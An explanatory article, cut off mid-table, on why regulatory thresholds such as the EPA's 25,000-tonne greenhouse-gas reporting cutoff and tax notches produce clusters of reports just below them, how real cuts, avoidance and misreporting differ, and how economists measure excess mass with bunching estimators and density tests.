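# Manipulated reporting and real behaviour change near regulatory thresholds

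## Why thresholds invite reports just below them

A regulatory threshold, or cutoff, is the value of a measured quantity at which a rule starts or stops applying. Tax codes set thresholds in income, environmental laws in tonnes of pollutant, and some recent laws on artificial intelligence in the amount of computation used to train a model. Thresholds spare small parties a burden that would bring the government little in return. They also give everyone near the threshold a reason to end up on the side with the lighter burden, and in many regimes those parties report the measured quantity themselves.

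### A plant that counts its own emissions

In the United States, many kinds of industrial plant must file a yearly greenhouse-gas report with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they emit 25,000 tonnes or more of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that expresses every greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), the rule that created this duty, requires sources above certain levels only to monitor and report their emissions, not to cut them. The duty may not last. EPA has proposed abolishing most of the programme but has not yet decided whether to do so, and it has postponed the deadline for 2025 reports to March 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026).

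Under the rule's text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the owner or operator calculates the year's emissions from company records, using methods that the rule lists. The operator may choose any of four methods for carbon dioxide from ordinary fuel burning. The total excludes carbon dioxide from burning biomass but includes carbon dioxide that the plant captures and sends elsewhere.

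The true quantity is what the plant emitted in the year, counted as the rule defines it, and the reported quantity is what the operator tells the EPA. If a plant burned enough gas to emit 27,000 tonnes but reported 24,800, the true quantity is still 27,000. Because the rule allows several methods of calculating emissions, two honest operators with identical boilers could arrive at slightly different totals. The true quantity is therefore slightly uncertain near the threshold, even for someone with full access to the records.

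Only the operator routinely has access to the plant's fuel bills, meter readings and production logs, while the EPA sees the report. Another part of the eCFR requires a plant representative to certify each report under penalty of law. According to the EPA's *How are emissions data verified?*, the agency reviews reports electronically and sends auditors to some sites, but does not require an outside verifier. But a plant that has never been in the programme and puts its emissions at 24,900 tonnes files no report, so the agency has no figure to review.

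### Notches and kinks

Suppose that reporting costs the plant 100,000 dollars a year in monitoring, staff and consultants, and that the plant earns 10 dollars of profit for every tonne it emits. These are round numbers for illustration, and real reporting costs may be very different. Just under 25,000 tonnes, the plant makes about 250,000 dollars. One more tonne brings in 10 dollars but triggers the full 100,000-dollar reporting cost. Economists call this kind of threshold a notch because the total burden jumps at the cutoff.

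At a kink, only the rate on the next unit changes. If the government dropped the reporting duty and instead charged 5 dollars for each tonne above 25,000, the first tonne over the line would still leave 5 dollars of profit after the charge. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of research on kinks and notches, describes a kink as a break in the slope of someone's set of options and a notch as a break in its level.

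| Emissions in the year (tonnes) | Profit with no rule | Profit with a notch (100,000 dollars due from 25,000 tonnes) | Profit with a kink (5 dollars on each tonne above 25,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 25,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 26,000 | 260,000 | 160,000 | 255,000 |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 275,000 |
| 35,000 | 350,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| 40,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 325,000 |

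With the notch, profit drops by 100,000 dollars at 25,000 tonnes and returns to 250,000 dollars only at 35,000 tonnes. A plant between those two points does more work for less profit than one that stops just short of 25,000 tonnes. The width of this range is the cost of the duty divided by the profit per tonne, which is 100,000 divided by 10, or 10,000 tonnes. A plant can therefore gain by forgoing up to 10,000 tonnes to stay below the threshold.

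Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a study of Pakistani income tax records, call the equivalent stretch of income a region of strictly dominated choice, because a person inside it could have more money and more free time by moving down to the cutoff. They give its width as

(ΔT + Δt · z*) / (1 − t − Δt)

where z* is the cutoff income, t the tax rate below it, Δt the rise in the rate at the cutoff and ΔT any fixed sum that falls due there. The top of the fraction is the jump in the tax bill. The bottom is what the person keeps of each further unit of income.

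Shaviro (2010), a tax-law professor, imagines a 10 per cent tax on all the income of anyone who earns 100,000 dollars or more. Someone whose income rises from 99,999.99 to 100,000 dollars pays 10,000 dollars in tax for one extra cent. The formula gives 10,000 divided by 0.9, about 11,111 dollars, so nobody should want an income between 100,000 and roughly 111,111 dollars. If the first 100,000 dollars were exempt, the same 10 per cent rate would create a kink, and each extra cent above that would add a tenth of a cent in tax.

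A notch also gives some plants that would emit above the dominated range a reason to stop at the line, because the last tonnes a plant emits in a year usually earn less than the first ones. Suppose a plant would emit 38,000 tonnes without the rule, and the 13,000 tonnes above the line earn it an average of 7 dollars each. Those tonnes bring in 91,000 dollars, which is less than the duty, so this plant also does better by stopping at the line. Kleven and Waseem get the same result for people, who weigh extra income against the effort of earning it: everyone who would have earned an income within some interval above the cutoff moves down to it, and that interval is wider than the dominated range.

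The greenhouse-gas rule gives plants a further reason to stay below the threshold, beyond the cost of a single year's reporting. According to the eCFR text, a plant that crosses the line once must keep reporting until it has spent five consecutive years under 25,000 tonnes, or three under 15,000. One busy year therefore commits the operator to six annual reports, or four if emissions then stay under 15,000 tonnes. At the invented cost of 100,000 dollars per report, a one-off order that added 5,000 tonnes would bring 50,000 dollars of profit and up to 600,000 dollars of reporting costs. The exit rule matters most to plants whose emissions hover around the threshold, and hardly at all to a plant that expects to stay at 30,000 tonnes for good.

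Kinks create a much weaker incentive to stop at the threshold. In the last column of the table, profit always rises with emissions, so a plant that makes 10 dollars on its next tonne has no reason to stop. Only a plant whose next tonne would earn less than 5 dollars stops at the threshold, and it gives up very little by doing so.

### What the pile-up looks like

In a histogram of plants by reported emissions, with bins 1,000 tonnes wide, the bars should change gradually from one to the next if there is no cutoff, because nothing about making cement or glass changes abruptly at 25,000 tonnes. Suppose each bin around there would hold about 50 plants without the notch. If the notch leads half of the plants between 25,000 and 35,000 tonnes to move below it, each bar in that range drops to about 25, and about 250 additional plants appear just below the cutoff.

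This crowding is called bunching, an unusually large number of reports just on the favourable side of a threshold. The 250 are the excess mass, the number beyond what we would expect without the threshold. In real data, researchers have to estimate that expected number. A notch should produce a pile of reports below the threshold and a hole above it, while a kink where the rate rises produces only the pile.

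In real histograms, the pile tends to be a hump spread over several bins. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from this pattern. The spread makes sense because an operator in March does not know what orders, weather and breakdowns the rest of the year will bring, so a careful one will aim for 23,500 tonnes rather than 24,999.

The range just above a threshold is rarely empty. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90 per cent of the wage earners in the dominated ranges of the Pakistani tax had not moved, and nor had 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed. These people would have been better off below the notch whatever their preferences. They tended to have less experience of filing and to score lower on other signs of sophistication, which suggests they did not know about the notch or misread it. An industrial company with an environmental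 compliance department is probably less likely to miss a 100,000-dollar jump in costs, but a small cluster of reports below a threshold is still weak evidence that the incentive was small.

Most plants below a reporting threshold file nothing, so the EPA's records would show the gap just above the threshold but much less of the cluster just below it, apart from plants still completing their five years of required reporting. Income tax is easier to study because people file returns on both sides of a bracket boundary.

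### Two plants in the same bar

The histogram shows reported quantities, so a plant can reach the bar just under 25,000 tonnes in more than one way. It can lower the true quantity by running fewer hours, burning a cleaner fuel or turning down an order. It can also operate as before and report a lower number. Lawful rearrangements, such as moving a production run from December to January, fall between the two.

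Operators are tempted to report a lower number because the regulator cannot see the true one. Bernasconi, Buso and colleagues (2025) build this into their model of a taxpayer at a notch in *Tax Notches in the Lab*. The tax authority sees the declared income and audits it with some probability. An audit reveals the true income and leads to a fine larger than the unpaid tax. The taxpayer also bears a private cost of lying, part of it fixed and part growing with the amount hidden, so the model allows for people who would not lie for any likely gain.

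The same reasoning applies to the plant, leaving aside the private cost for now. A plant that emits 30,000 tonnes and reports them keeps 200,000 dollars. If it cuts emissions to just under 25,000 tonnes, it keeps 250,000 dollars. If it still emits 30,000 tonnes but reports less than 25,000, it keeps 300,000 dollars minus the expected penalty. Lying is therefore more profitable than cutting emissions when the expected penalty is under 50,000 dollars. If the chance of discovery is one in twenty, the penalty must exceed a million dollars for cutting emissions to be more profitable.

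A plant at 26,000 tonnes can avoid the report honestly for only 10,000 dollars, so a penalty of 200,000 dollars at the same odds is enough to deter it from lying. The gain from lying therefore grows with the distance from the line up to 35,000 tonnes, where paying for the report becomes the best honest choice and the gain levels off at 100,000 dollars. The lie also gets bigger with distance. A plant at 60,000 tonnes would have to hide more than half of its fuel, which an auditor would find far more easily than a missing 2,000 tonnes.

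A plant has reason to stop just below the threshold, whether it gets there honestly or not, because the duty disappears entirely there. Going lower saves neither kind of plant anything. It costs the honest plant 10 dollars a tonne and makes the dishonest plant's report harder to defend, so both end up in the same bar.

If a plant really cuts its emissions from 30,000 to 24,900 tonnes, 5,100 fewer tonnes go into the air and the EPA is right to treat it as a small emitter. If the operator only changes the number, the plant still emits all 30,000 tonnes, the national total is too low, and the EPA misses a plant that the rule was written to cover. Audits would catch the second operator but do nothing about the first, who has broken no rule. If most of the reports just below the threshold reflect real cuts, a regulator who dislikes the clustering has to change the threshold, for example by phasing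 the duty in so that it does not all apply at once.

Whether a real change is welcome depends on the rule's purpose. A city that cleans its air to meet a pollution target has done what the target was meant to achieve. Someone who turns down work to stay under a tax notch produces less and pays less tax, and the government gains nothing. The greenhouse-gas rule is meant to collect emissions data, so a plant that shrinks to avoid filing helps the climate a little but leaves the EPA with less information.

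In the field, it is hard to tell how much bunching at a threshold comes from false reports and how much from real changes in behaviour, because outsiders don't see the true quantity. Bernasconi and colleagues avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose how much effort to put in, which set their income, and then how much of that income to declare. Some subjects faced a single proportional tax rate and others a notched system with a lower rate up to a threshold. In each system, some could evade and others could not. Under the notch, subjects bunched at the threshold whether or not they could evade. Those who adjusted their effort were mainly subjects who would otherwise have earned more than the threshold.

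The adjustments in evasion came mainly from below. The low rate probably reduced the tax on honest reporting enough that subjects who would have declared very little raised their declarations as far as the threshold. The rate of underreporting fell. A filing duty offers no such reward for reporting more, so there is little reason to expect the same from the plant. The working paper studied laboratory subjects, so it doesn't show the mix of real and reporting responses among firms. It does show that both can contribute to the same cluster of reports at a single notch, even when nothing else about the rules differs.

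Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer the true quantity from a second measurement or from how the reported values are distributed. They have done this longest with income tax, and have also studied American emissions reports and Chinese cities' air-quality readings relative to official targets. The newest case is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, which developers also count themselves.

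## Changing activity, rearranging it or misstating it

A plant that cuts its emissions to get under a threshold is making a real response. A plant that moves a production run into January is practising avoidance, which is a lawful change in timing, classification or accounting that lowers the measured quantity but leaves the activity much the same. A plant that reports a number other than the true one, as the rule defines it, is misreporting, which tax lawyers call evasion.

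Tax economists have long studied how people choose among these responses. In *Reducing Informality*, Kanbur and Keen (2015) point out that a firm may pay no tax because it is small, because it shrank to stay under a limit, or because it cheats. They add that the reason can matter to policymakers as much as the unpaid tax.

### Which responses are largest

In *Tax Systems*, the tax economist Joel Slemrod (2002) ranked responses to taxation by size. The timing of transactions responds most. Financial and accounting arrangements, some of which he calls "renaming", come next. Real decisions about how much to work, save and invest respond least.

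The ranking rests mainly on two American reforms, the tax cuts of 1981 and the Tax Reform Act of 1986. The 1986 Act raised the tax on capital gains from 1987, and investors rushed to sell assets before the end of 1986. Slemrod reports that the temporary effect of a rate change on asset sales is much larger than the permanent effect. Researchers have also found that taxes affect when people exercise stock options, marry and have children.

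The same Act provides the main evidence for renaming. It lowered the top rate on personal income from 50 per cent in 1986 to 28 per cent in 1988, and the reported income of the highest earners jumped. According to Slemrod, most of the increase was income that people had moved between years or between taxes, and little came from extra work. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, explains that most corporations could choose to have their profits taxed as the owners' personal income, and that doing so became cheaper. Profits therefore moved from corporate to personal tax returns without the businesses having to do anything differently.

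This is good evidence about rich Americans in the 1980s, but it is less conclusive about how much of the jump was due to tax. High incomes were already growing faster than other incomes for other reasons, and they surged again in the mid-1990s with no tax change to explain it, which led researchers to lower their estimates of the tax effect. The reforms also changed tax rates, whereas a threshold gives people a target to stay under. Postponing output until January helps a plant whose emissions hover around 25,000 tonnes. A plant that emits 27,000 tonnes every year gains at most one year under the threshold, because the postponed tonnes count towards the next year's total.

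The ranking does not include evasion, which Slemrod discusses separately. He cites an estimate by the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, that about 15 per cent of the income tax due went unpaid. He also warns that most research on responses to taxation uses reported incomes, so what looks like a real response may be partly evasion.

Real activity responds weakly, perhaps because people do not want to change how much they work or save. They may also have easier ways to lower their tax, a possibility that Slemrod raised in *Do Taxes Matter?* (1992). If the second explanation is right, closing off those easier ways would make people change their activity more.

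### Choosing the true and the reported quantity together

According to Bernasconi and colleagues, the first model in which a taxpayer decides both how much to earn and how much to declare appeared in Pencavel (1979), *A note on income tax evasion, labor supply, and nonlinear tax schedules*. Their own model puts this joint choice in the simpler form that Kleven and others use in field research, where each extra dollar is worth the same to the taxpayer. Someone who earns L and declares X at a single tax rate t expects to end up with

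L − tX − pft(L − X) − v(L) − k(L − X) − q

where p is the chance of an audit, f the fine as a multiple of the unpaid tax, and v(L) the cost of the effort needed to earn L. The last two terms are the private cost of lying: k is the part that grows with the amount hidden, and q is the fixed part, which is zero for an honest report.

If the taxpayer hides some income but not all of it, the best choice satisfies two first-order conditions, which say that no small change in either L or X would leave the taxpayer better off:

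v′(L) = 1 − t

k′(L − X) = t(1 − pf)

The prime marks the cost of one more unit. Under the first condition, people work until the cost of the effort to earn another dollar equals what they keep of it after tax. Under the second, they hide income until hiding another dollar costs as much as the tax it is expected to save. In Bernasconi and colleagues' experiment, the standard tax rate was 40 per cent, the chance of an audit was 10 per cent and the fine was twice the unpaid tax. Hiding another euro therefore saved an expected 0.4 × (1 − 0.2), or 32 cents. At the 10 per cent rate that applied below their notch, the expected saving was only 8 cents.

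The fixed cost q does not depend on how much the person hides, so it appears in neither condition. It determines whether they lie at all, which we find by comparing the best honest choice with the best dishonest one. A threshold requires the same kind of comparison.

### An invented case

Suppose an entity would be d units above a cutoff if there were no rule. It can cut its activity to just under the cutoff, which costs d squared because each unit it gives up is worth more than the one before. It can keep its activity unchanged and report a figure just under the cutoff, which costs 3 + d, where 3 is the fixed cost of lying and d covers the expected penalty and the trouble of hiding each unit. Or it can report honestly and comply with the rule, which costs 9.

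| Units above the cutoff (d) | Cost of cutting (d²) | Cost of lying (3 + d) | Cost of complying | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | Cut |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Cut |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 | Lie |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 9 | Lie |
| 7 | 49 | 10 | 9 | Comply |

Cutting and lying cost the same when d² = 3 + d, at about d = 2.3. Lying and complying cost the same at d = 6. The entity therefore cuts activity up to about 2.3, lies from there to 6 and complies beyond that. If lying were impossible, it would cut activity up to d = 3 and comply beyond that. Most entities that lie would otherwise have complied, but those between 2.3 and 3 would have cut activity.

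The entity can do slightly better by combining a cut with a lie. Hiding half a unit costs 0.5, but cutting the first half-unit costs only 0.25, so the cheapest way to lie is to cut half a unit and hide the rest. This lowers the cost of lying to 2.75 + d and moves the borders to about 2.2 and 6.25. Kopczuk describes the general principle for lawful tax planning, where people use each method until removing another dollar from their taxable income costs the same by every method. A plant that files a false report may therefore also have made a small real reduction, so evidence that it burned somewhat less fuel does not prove that the report is true.

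The mix of real change and manipulated reporting depends on how much the cost of hiding rises with the true quantity. Slemrod, in *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation*, considers the extreme case in which the cost of avoidance depends only on the reported figure. Taxation then gives people no incentive to work less, whatever their preferences, because someone who has settled on a number to report can earn another dollar and leave it off the return at no extra cost.

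### How enforcement moves the borders

More audits make each hidden unit riskier, so they raise the part of the lying cost that grows with d. Better measurement can raise the fixed part. For example, if a plant has to install an automatic meter, the operator must tamper with it to misreport even a small amount.

| Enforcement | Cost of lying | Cuts up to | Lies between | Complies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
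| Original case | 3 + d | 2.3 | 2.3 and 6 | 6 |
| More audits | 3 + 1.5d | 2.6 | 2.6 and 4 | 4 |
| Better measurement | 5 + d | 2.8 | 2.8 and 4 | 4 |
| Many more audits | 3 + 2d | 3 | No lying | 3 |

With many more audits, the range of entities that report just under the cutoff shrinks from 6 units to 3. If entities are spread evenly above the cutoff, the excess of reports just under it halves. But total real cutting rises by about 70 per cent, because entities between 2.3 and 3 units above the cutoff now cut. A regulator that judged the rule only by the excess could easily miss this increase.

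If the cost of complying falls from 9 to 5, lying also disappears without extra audits, because wherever lying costs less than complying, cutting costs even less. Conversely, if the meter in the "better measurement" row adds 2 to the cost of complying, the upper border goes back from 4 to 6, and the meter's only effect on lying is that a few of the entities nearest the cutoff switch to cutting.

Real taxpayers respond to the threat of an audit in different ways. Slemrod describes an experiment in which the Minnesota tax authority wrote to a random group of taxpayers to say that it would closely examine their next returns. Compared with a control group, people on low and middle incomes increased their tax payments, especially those with self-employment or farm income, which is easier to hide. The tax reported by people on high incomes fell sharply. Slemrod suggests that they may have seen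 the letter as the start of a long negotiation and the return as their opening bid.

### Five groups around one threshold

*Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance* (Kanbur and Keen, 2014) applies this kind of comparison to a whole population. Each person has a maximum income they could earn and chooses whatever leaves them with the most money. People above the threshold owe tax on their entire income, which makes the threshold a notch, and anyone who pays tax also bears a fixed paperwork cost. People can cheat by disappearing from the tax system or claiming to be under the threshold, which costs them a fixed share of their income. They can also file above the threshold and declare only part of what they earned, at a cost that rises with income.

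To show who responds in which way, this example assumes a threshold of 100, a tax rate of 20 per cent and paperwork that costs 30. It also assumes that staying out of the tax system dishonestly costs 30 per cent of income, and that people who understate their income above the threshold declare half of it, at a cost of their income squared divided by 4,000. These numbers are invented, but the groups and their names, including "bounder" and "cad" (old English insults for dishonourable men), are Kanbur and Keen's.

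| Group | Potential income | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 100 | Earn it all and owe nothing | At 80, keeps 80 |
| Adjusters | 100 to 143 | Earn just under 100 | At 120, keeps about 100; full honest earnings would leave 66 |
| Bounders | 143 to 200 | Earn it all and claim to be under 100, or vanish | At 160, keeps 112; adjusting would leave about 100 |
| Cads | 200 to 400 | Earn it all and declare half | At 300, keeps 217.50; full honesty would leave 210 |
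| Fully compliant | Over 400 | Earn it all and declare it all | At 500, keeps 370; declaring half would leave 357.50 |

As in the simpler case, those just over the threshold change their activity, those further up lie and those at the top comply. The cads, absent from the simpler case, appear because a tax, unlike a fixed duty, depends on the amount, so even someone who admits to being above the threshold can gain by understating that amount.

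Raising the threshold to 110 moves the border between adjusters and bounders from 143 to 157. Some people then stop cheating and honestly earn 110, while the cads and compliant taxpayers stay where they are and tax revenue does not change. At a threshold of 140, the bounders disappear. Kanbur and Keen conclude that, in their model, the best threshold is high enough to eliminate bounders, because honest people below it can then earn more without reducing tax revenue. They acknowledge that real people differ in more than income, so the actual groups would overlap.

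In the model, false reports can also fill the gap above a threshold. In the example, someone who earned 240 declares 120, which is in the range where an honest person would be better off stopping at 100. Kanbur and Keen note that these declarations would be prime targets for audits, although honest people whose income was hard to predict can also report incomes in that range.

Some cheats never appear in the data. Nobody owes tax below the threshold in this model, so a bounder has no reason to claim 99 instead of 40, or to file at all. Kanbur and Keen cite research finding that about 7 per cent of Americans who should have filed a tax return did not, and that about 15 per cent of the firms in a sample from Cameroon were evaders who had never had contact with the tax authorities. In the invented case, by contrast, hiding each unit is costly, so liars stay near the line. Bernasconi and colleagues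 point out that even a low tax below the notch changes this, because the amount declared then affects the bill. Some people then declare all their income, some declare part of it, and only those who declare nothing are invisible to the tax authority.

Kanbur and Keen leave out a common form of avoidance, splitting a business into several units that are each below the threshold. Whether this is lawful depends on whether the tax rules count the units together.

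### What each response leaves behind

| Response | True quantity | Report | Lawful? | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting activity | Falls below the cutoff | Accurate | Yes | Fuel use, output or hours fall too |
| Moving activity to another year | Falls this year and rises in another | Accurate | Usually | A dip before the year ends and a surge after it |
| Splitting or relabelling | Total stays about the same | Accurate for each part | Yes, unless the rules count the parts together | New small entities, or a matching rise in another category |
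| Choosing a favourable estimation method | Unchanged | Lower, within the permitted range | Yes, if the rule leaves the choice open | A switch of method as the total nears the cutoff |
| Falsely reporting less than the cutoff | Unchanged or slightly lower | Too low | No | A mismatch with bills, meters or a third-party report, such as one from a bank |
| Illegally failing to report | Unchanged | None | No | Activity in other records but no filing |
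| Understating a figure above the cutoff | Mostly unchanged | Too low, but above the cutoff | No | The same mismatch, sometimes with a report just above the cutoff |

None of these traces is conclusive. Output can fall because a customer went bankrupt, and a plant may change its method because it bought a better meter.

Some responses are hard to assign to one row. Slemrod found signs that the timing of deaths responds to changes in the estate tax, which is due on what a person leaves behind. When a tax cut is coming, a few more people appear to die after it takes effect. Some may really have lived longer, but he notes that part of the effect may be in the reported date of death, as when a family falsely reports that a Saturday death happened on Monday.

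Real activity can also serve an accounting purpose. For many years, the income of American companies' affiliates in Puerto Rico went almost untaxed. Slemrod's statistical model of firm-level data suggests that American companies invested on the island mainly for the chance to shift income there. Conversely, a plant can accept a permit limit it was never likely to exceed, which changes its legal position but not what it does.

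Tampering with a meter's surroundings is harder to classify. Suppose city workers spray water around an official air monitor on dusty days. The monitor correctly records the air that reaches it, and nobody alters the log. If the rule is about the air in the district, the reported figure is false. If the rule defines the quantity as whatever the monitor records, the figure is technically correct, and the regulator needs a separate ban on interfering with the site. Closing the road beside the monitor is also hard to classify, because people who live on that street do breathe cleaner air. The closure counts as a real response for the district if the traffic stopped, but not if it just moved a few streets away.

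Choosing a favourable estimation method is usually avoidance. Operators under the greenhouse-gas rule can choose between methods, and so can developers who count training compute. If one permitted method gives 25,300 tonnes and another gives 24,800, an operator who picks the second to stay below the cutoff has not lied. The operator has lied if the second method gave 24,800 only because someone recorded too little fuel use. A regulator who saw only the total would need the fuel records to tell these cases apart.

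## Measuring an excess of reports below a threshold

A regulator that sees only the reported totals can still measure the excess of reports just under the threshold, using a method economists call the bunching estimator. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) used the pile-up at kinks in the American income tax to measure how strongly people respond to tax rates. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) fitted a curve to Danish tax data to estimate what the histogram would have looked like without the kink. Kleven and Waseem adapted the method to notches.

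### From histogram to excess

Suppose every plant in an industry has to report its emissions whatever its size, unlike under the greenhouse-gas rule, and an expensive duty applies at 25,000 tonnes and above. Two thousand plants report between 15,000 and 35,000 tonnes. A researcher sorts these reports into 20 bins, each 1,000 tonnes wide, with a bin edge at the cutoff so that no bin contains reports from both sides. Without the duty, each bin would hold about 100 reports.

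| Reported emissions (tonnes) | Reports observed | Reports expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 to 23,999 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 24,000 to 24,999 | 180 | 100 | +80 |
| 25,000 to 25,999 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 26,000 to 26,999 | 70 | 100 | −30 |
| 27,000 to 27,999 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 28,000 to 28,999 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The excess mass is 80 reports. The missing mass, the shortfall above the threshold, is 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 reports. The two are equal because every plant missing from above the threshold appears just below it.

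To estimate the third column, the researcher leaves out a window of bins around the cutoff, fits a smooth curve to the remaining bins and extends the curve through the window. Kleven and Waseem do this in a single regression:

c_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_j^p + γ_j W_j + ν_j

Here c_j is the number of reports in bin j, z_j is the level of emissions in that bin, p is the order of the polynomial (how many bends the curve may have) and ν_j is the error. W_j equals 1 for bins inside the window and 0 elsewhere, and each bin in the window has its own constant γ_j. Those constants absorb whatever is unusual in the window, so only the bins outside it determine the curve. The expected count, ĉ_j, is the polynomial part of the equation alone:

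ĉ_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + … + β_p z_j^p

Excess mass B = sum of (c_j − ĉ_j) over the window's bins below the cutoff

Missing mass M = sum of (ĉ_j − c_j) over the window's bins above the cutoff

The lower edge of the window is usually easy to see, because the pile starts abruptly. The upper edge is harder, because the shortfall fades out gradually. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, uses the fact that the two masses should be equal. He starts with a window that ends just above the cutoff, then widens it a little at a time and refits the curve until M equals B. With a flat line as the curve, the invented histogram gives:

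| Window runs from 24,000 to | Height of fitted line | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 97.8 | 82.2 | 37.8 |
| 27,000 | 99.4 | 80.6 | 68.8 |
| 28,000 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

If the window is too short, the depleted bins at 70 and 90 count as normal and pull the line down.

Researchers estimate the standard errors with a bootstrap. They take the gaps between the fitted curve and the actual counts, draw from them at random, and add the draws to the fitted counts to make an artificial histogram. They then repeat the whole estimate on that histogram. After many rounds, the standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error. Counts that average 100 typically vary by about 10 by chance, so the standard error in the example would be about 10 for the excess and about 19 for the missing mass, which covers three bins. An excess of 80 is therefore very unlikely to be due to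 chance.

The bootstrap covers only this random scatter. If the curve has the wrong shape, every artificial histogram contains the same mistake, so the standard error stays small.

### How far the reports moved

Dividing the excess number of reports by the expected number per tonne gives a range in tonnes. If 100 reports are expected per 1,000 tonnes, an excess of 80 reports corresponds to a range of 800 tonnes. With a threshold of 25,000 tonnes, the excess would be the same size if every plant between 25,000 and 25,800 tonnes had moved below the threshold and no larger plant had.

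The histogram differs from that because some plants stayed just above the line and others moved from more than 2,000 tonnes away. Kleven and Waseem use the dominated range to adjust for the plants that stayed. If the duty costs 10,000 dollars a year and a tonne earns 10 dollars of profit, the dominated range is 1,000 tonnes wide, which matches the first bin above the line. Of the 100 plants expected there, 60 remained. If inertia or ignorance held back the same 60 per cent everywhere, only 40 per cent of the plants that stood to gain moved, and the underlying response is 800 / 0.4, or 2,000 tonnes.

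Kleven and Waseem treat this figure as a lower bound, because plants further above the line gain less by moving and inertia probably holds back more of them. For an upper bound, they use the point where the observed and expected counts meet again, here 28,000 tonnes, or 3,000 above the line. Applying the same correction to their Pakistani data, they estimate that without such frictions bunching would be about ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed.

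Tax economists usually then calculate an elasticity, the percentage change in reported income when the share of each extra dollar that people keep after tax changes by 1 per cent. If that share falls by 16 per cent and reported income falls by 3.2 per cent, the elasticity is 0.2. Elasticities help predict the effect of a different tax rate, but estimating them requires much stronger assumptions than measuring the excess.

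### Testing for a jump at the cutoff

A density test asks only whether the number of reports changes abruptly at the cutoff. The economist Justin McCrary proposed the best-known version in 2008. It sorts the reports into very narrow bins and fits one smooth line to the bins on the left of the cutoff and another to those on the right, with most weight on the nearest bins. It then compares the heights at which the two lines reach the cutoff:

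θ = ln(height from the right) − ln(height from the left)

Without a jump, θ is zero. A crude estimate from only the two bins next to the threshold is ln(60/180), or −1.10, with a standard error of about 0.15, so the jump is far too large to be chance. Matias Cattaneo, Michael Jansson and Xinwei Ma published a test in 2020 that needs no bins. It estimates the density on each side of the threshold from the slope of a curve showing the share of reports at or below each value.

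McCrary designed his test for studies that estimate a rule's effect by comparing people just above a cutoff with people just below it. The comparison is fair only if people cannot choose their side. According to *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024), such designs are valid when people cannot fully control the measured quantity around the threshold, and researchers turn to bunching methods when they can. A jump in the density therefore casts doubt on a cutoff comparison, but it is what bunching methods are used to study.

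The density test assumes only that the histogram would have been continuous at the cutoff, whereas the bunching estimator depends on the curve having the right height across the whole window. But the test can miss a large response. If cautious operators aim for about 23,500 tonnes, the hump may have faded by 25,000, and the density can pass smoothly through the cutoff. At a kink, imprecise reports can scatter on both sides of the cutoff and also leave no jump. A significant result is weak evidence that the jump is large, because with enough reports even a 3 per cent jump is significant.

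### Round numbers, closures and small samples

People tend to report round numbers, and lawmakers often set thresholds at them. Kleven and Waseem found that almost 60 per cent of self-employed Pakistanis reported an income that was a multiple of 1,000 rupees, with larger clusters at multiples of 10,000 and 50,000. Some people apparently rounded their monthly income, which made 240,000 a more common annual figure than 230,000. Wage earners rounded much less, probably because they had payslips.

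Kleven and Waseem dealt with this in two ways. They estimated the excess using only people whose reported amounts were not multiples of a thousand, and they also estimated it for everyone, adding terms to the regression for each kind of round number. They used those terms to measure the heaps at round numbers where the tax does not change, and subtracted a similar heap at the notch. The second method works only if there are comparable round numbers without a notch. At the bottom of the Pakistani schedule, all the roundest numbers were notches, so they left that range out of their estimates for the full sample.

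An income exactly at a Pakistani notch still gets the lower tax rate, so rounding to the notch makes the excess look bigger. Under a rule that applies at "25,000 tonnes or more", rounding has the opposite effect, because an operator who rounds to 25,000 is covered by the rule. Suppose the bins that begin at 20,000 and 30,000 each held 15 more reports than their neighbours. The researcher should then expect about 115 reports in the bin that begins at 25,000, which makes the shortfall there 55 rather than 40.

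Some plants may close, move abroad or stop filing because of the duty. Kleven and Waseem argue that this hardly matters just above the threshold, where someone can escape the burden by giving up very little and so has no reason to quit. It can matter further up. If one plant in ten above 28,000 tonnes closed, each bin there would hold 90 reports instead of 100, and the curve would be fitted to 90 as the normal count. The estimated excess would change by only a few reports, but the closures would not show up as missing mass.

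Small samples make these estimates less precise. With a tenth as many plants, the example would have 18 reports below the line and 6, 7 and 9 above it, against 10 expected in each bin. The excess of 8 would have a standard error of about 3, so it would probably still be detectable. The missing mass of 8 would have a standard error of about 6 and could easily be due to chance. Wider bins would reduce the noise but also mix bunching plants with ordinary ones.

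The choice of window and curve can matter more than any of this. If the fitted curve in the main example were 10 per cent too high inside the window, the excess would fall from 80 to 70 and the missing mass would rise from 80 to 110. The missing mass is more sensitive because the error adds up across its bins. In this case the researcher could at least see from the mismatch between the two figures that something was wrong.

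At a kink there is no such warning. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, re-estimated one of Saez's examples, the point where American married couples in the 1960s began to pay income tax and the marginal rate rose from zero to about 16 per cent. They tried four windows:

| Income left out on each side of the kink (dollars) | Elasticity, Saez's method | Elasticity, Chetty and colleagues' method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
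|---|---|---|---|---|
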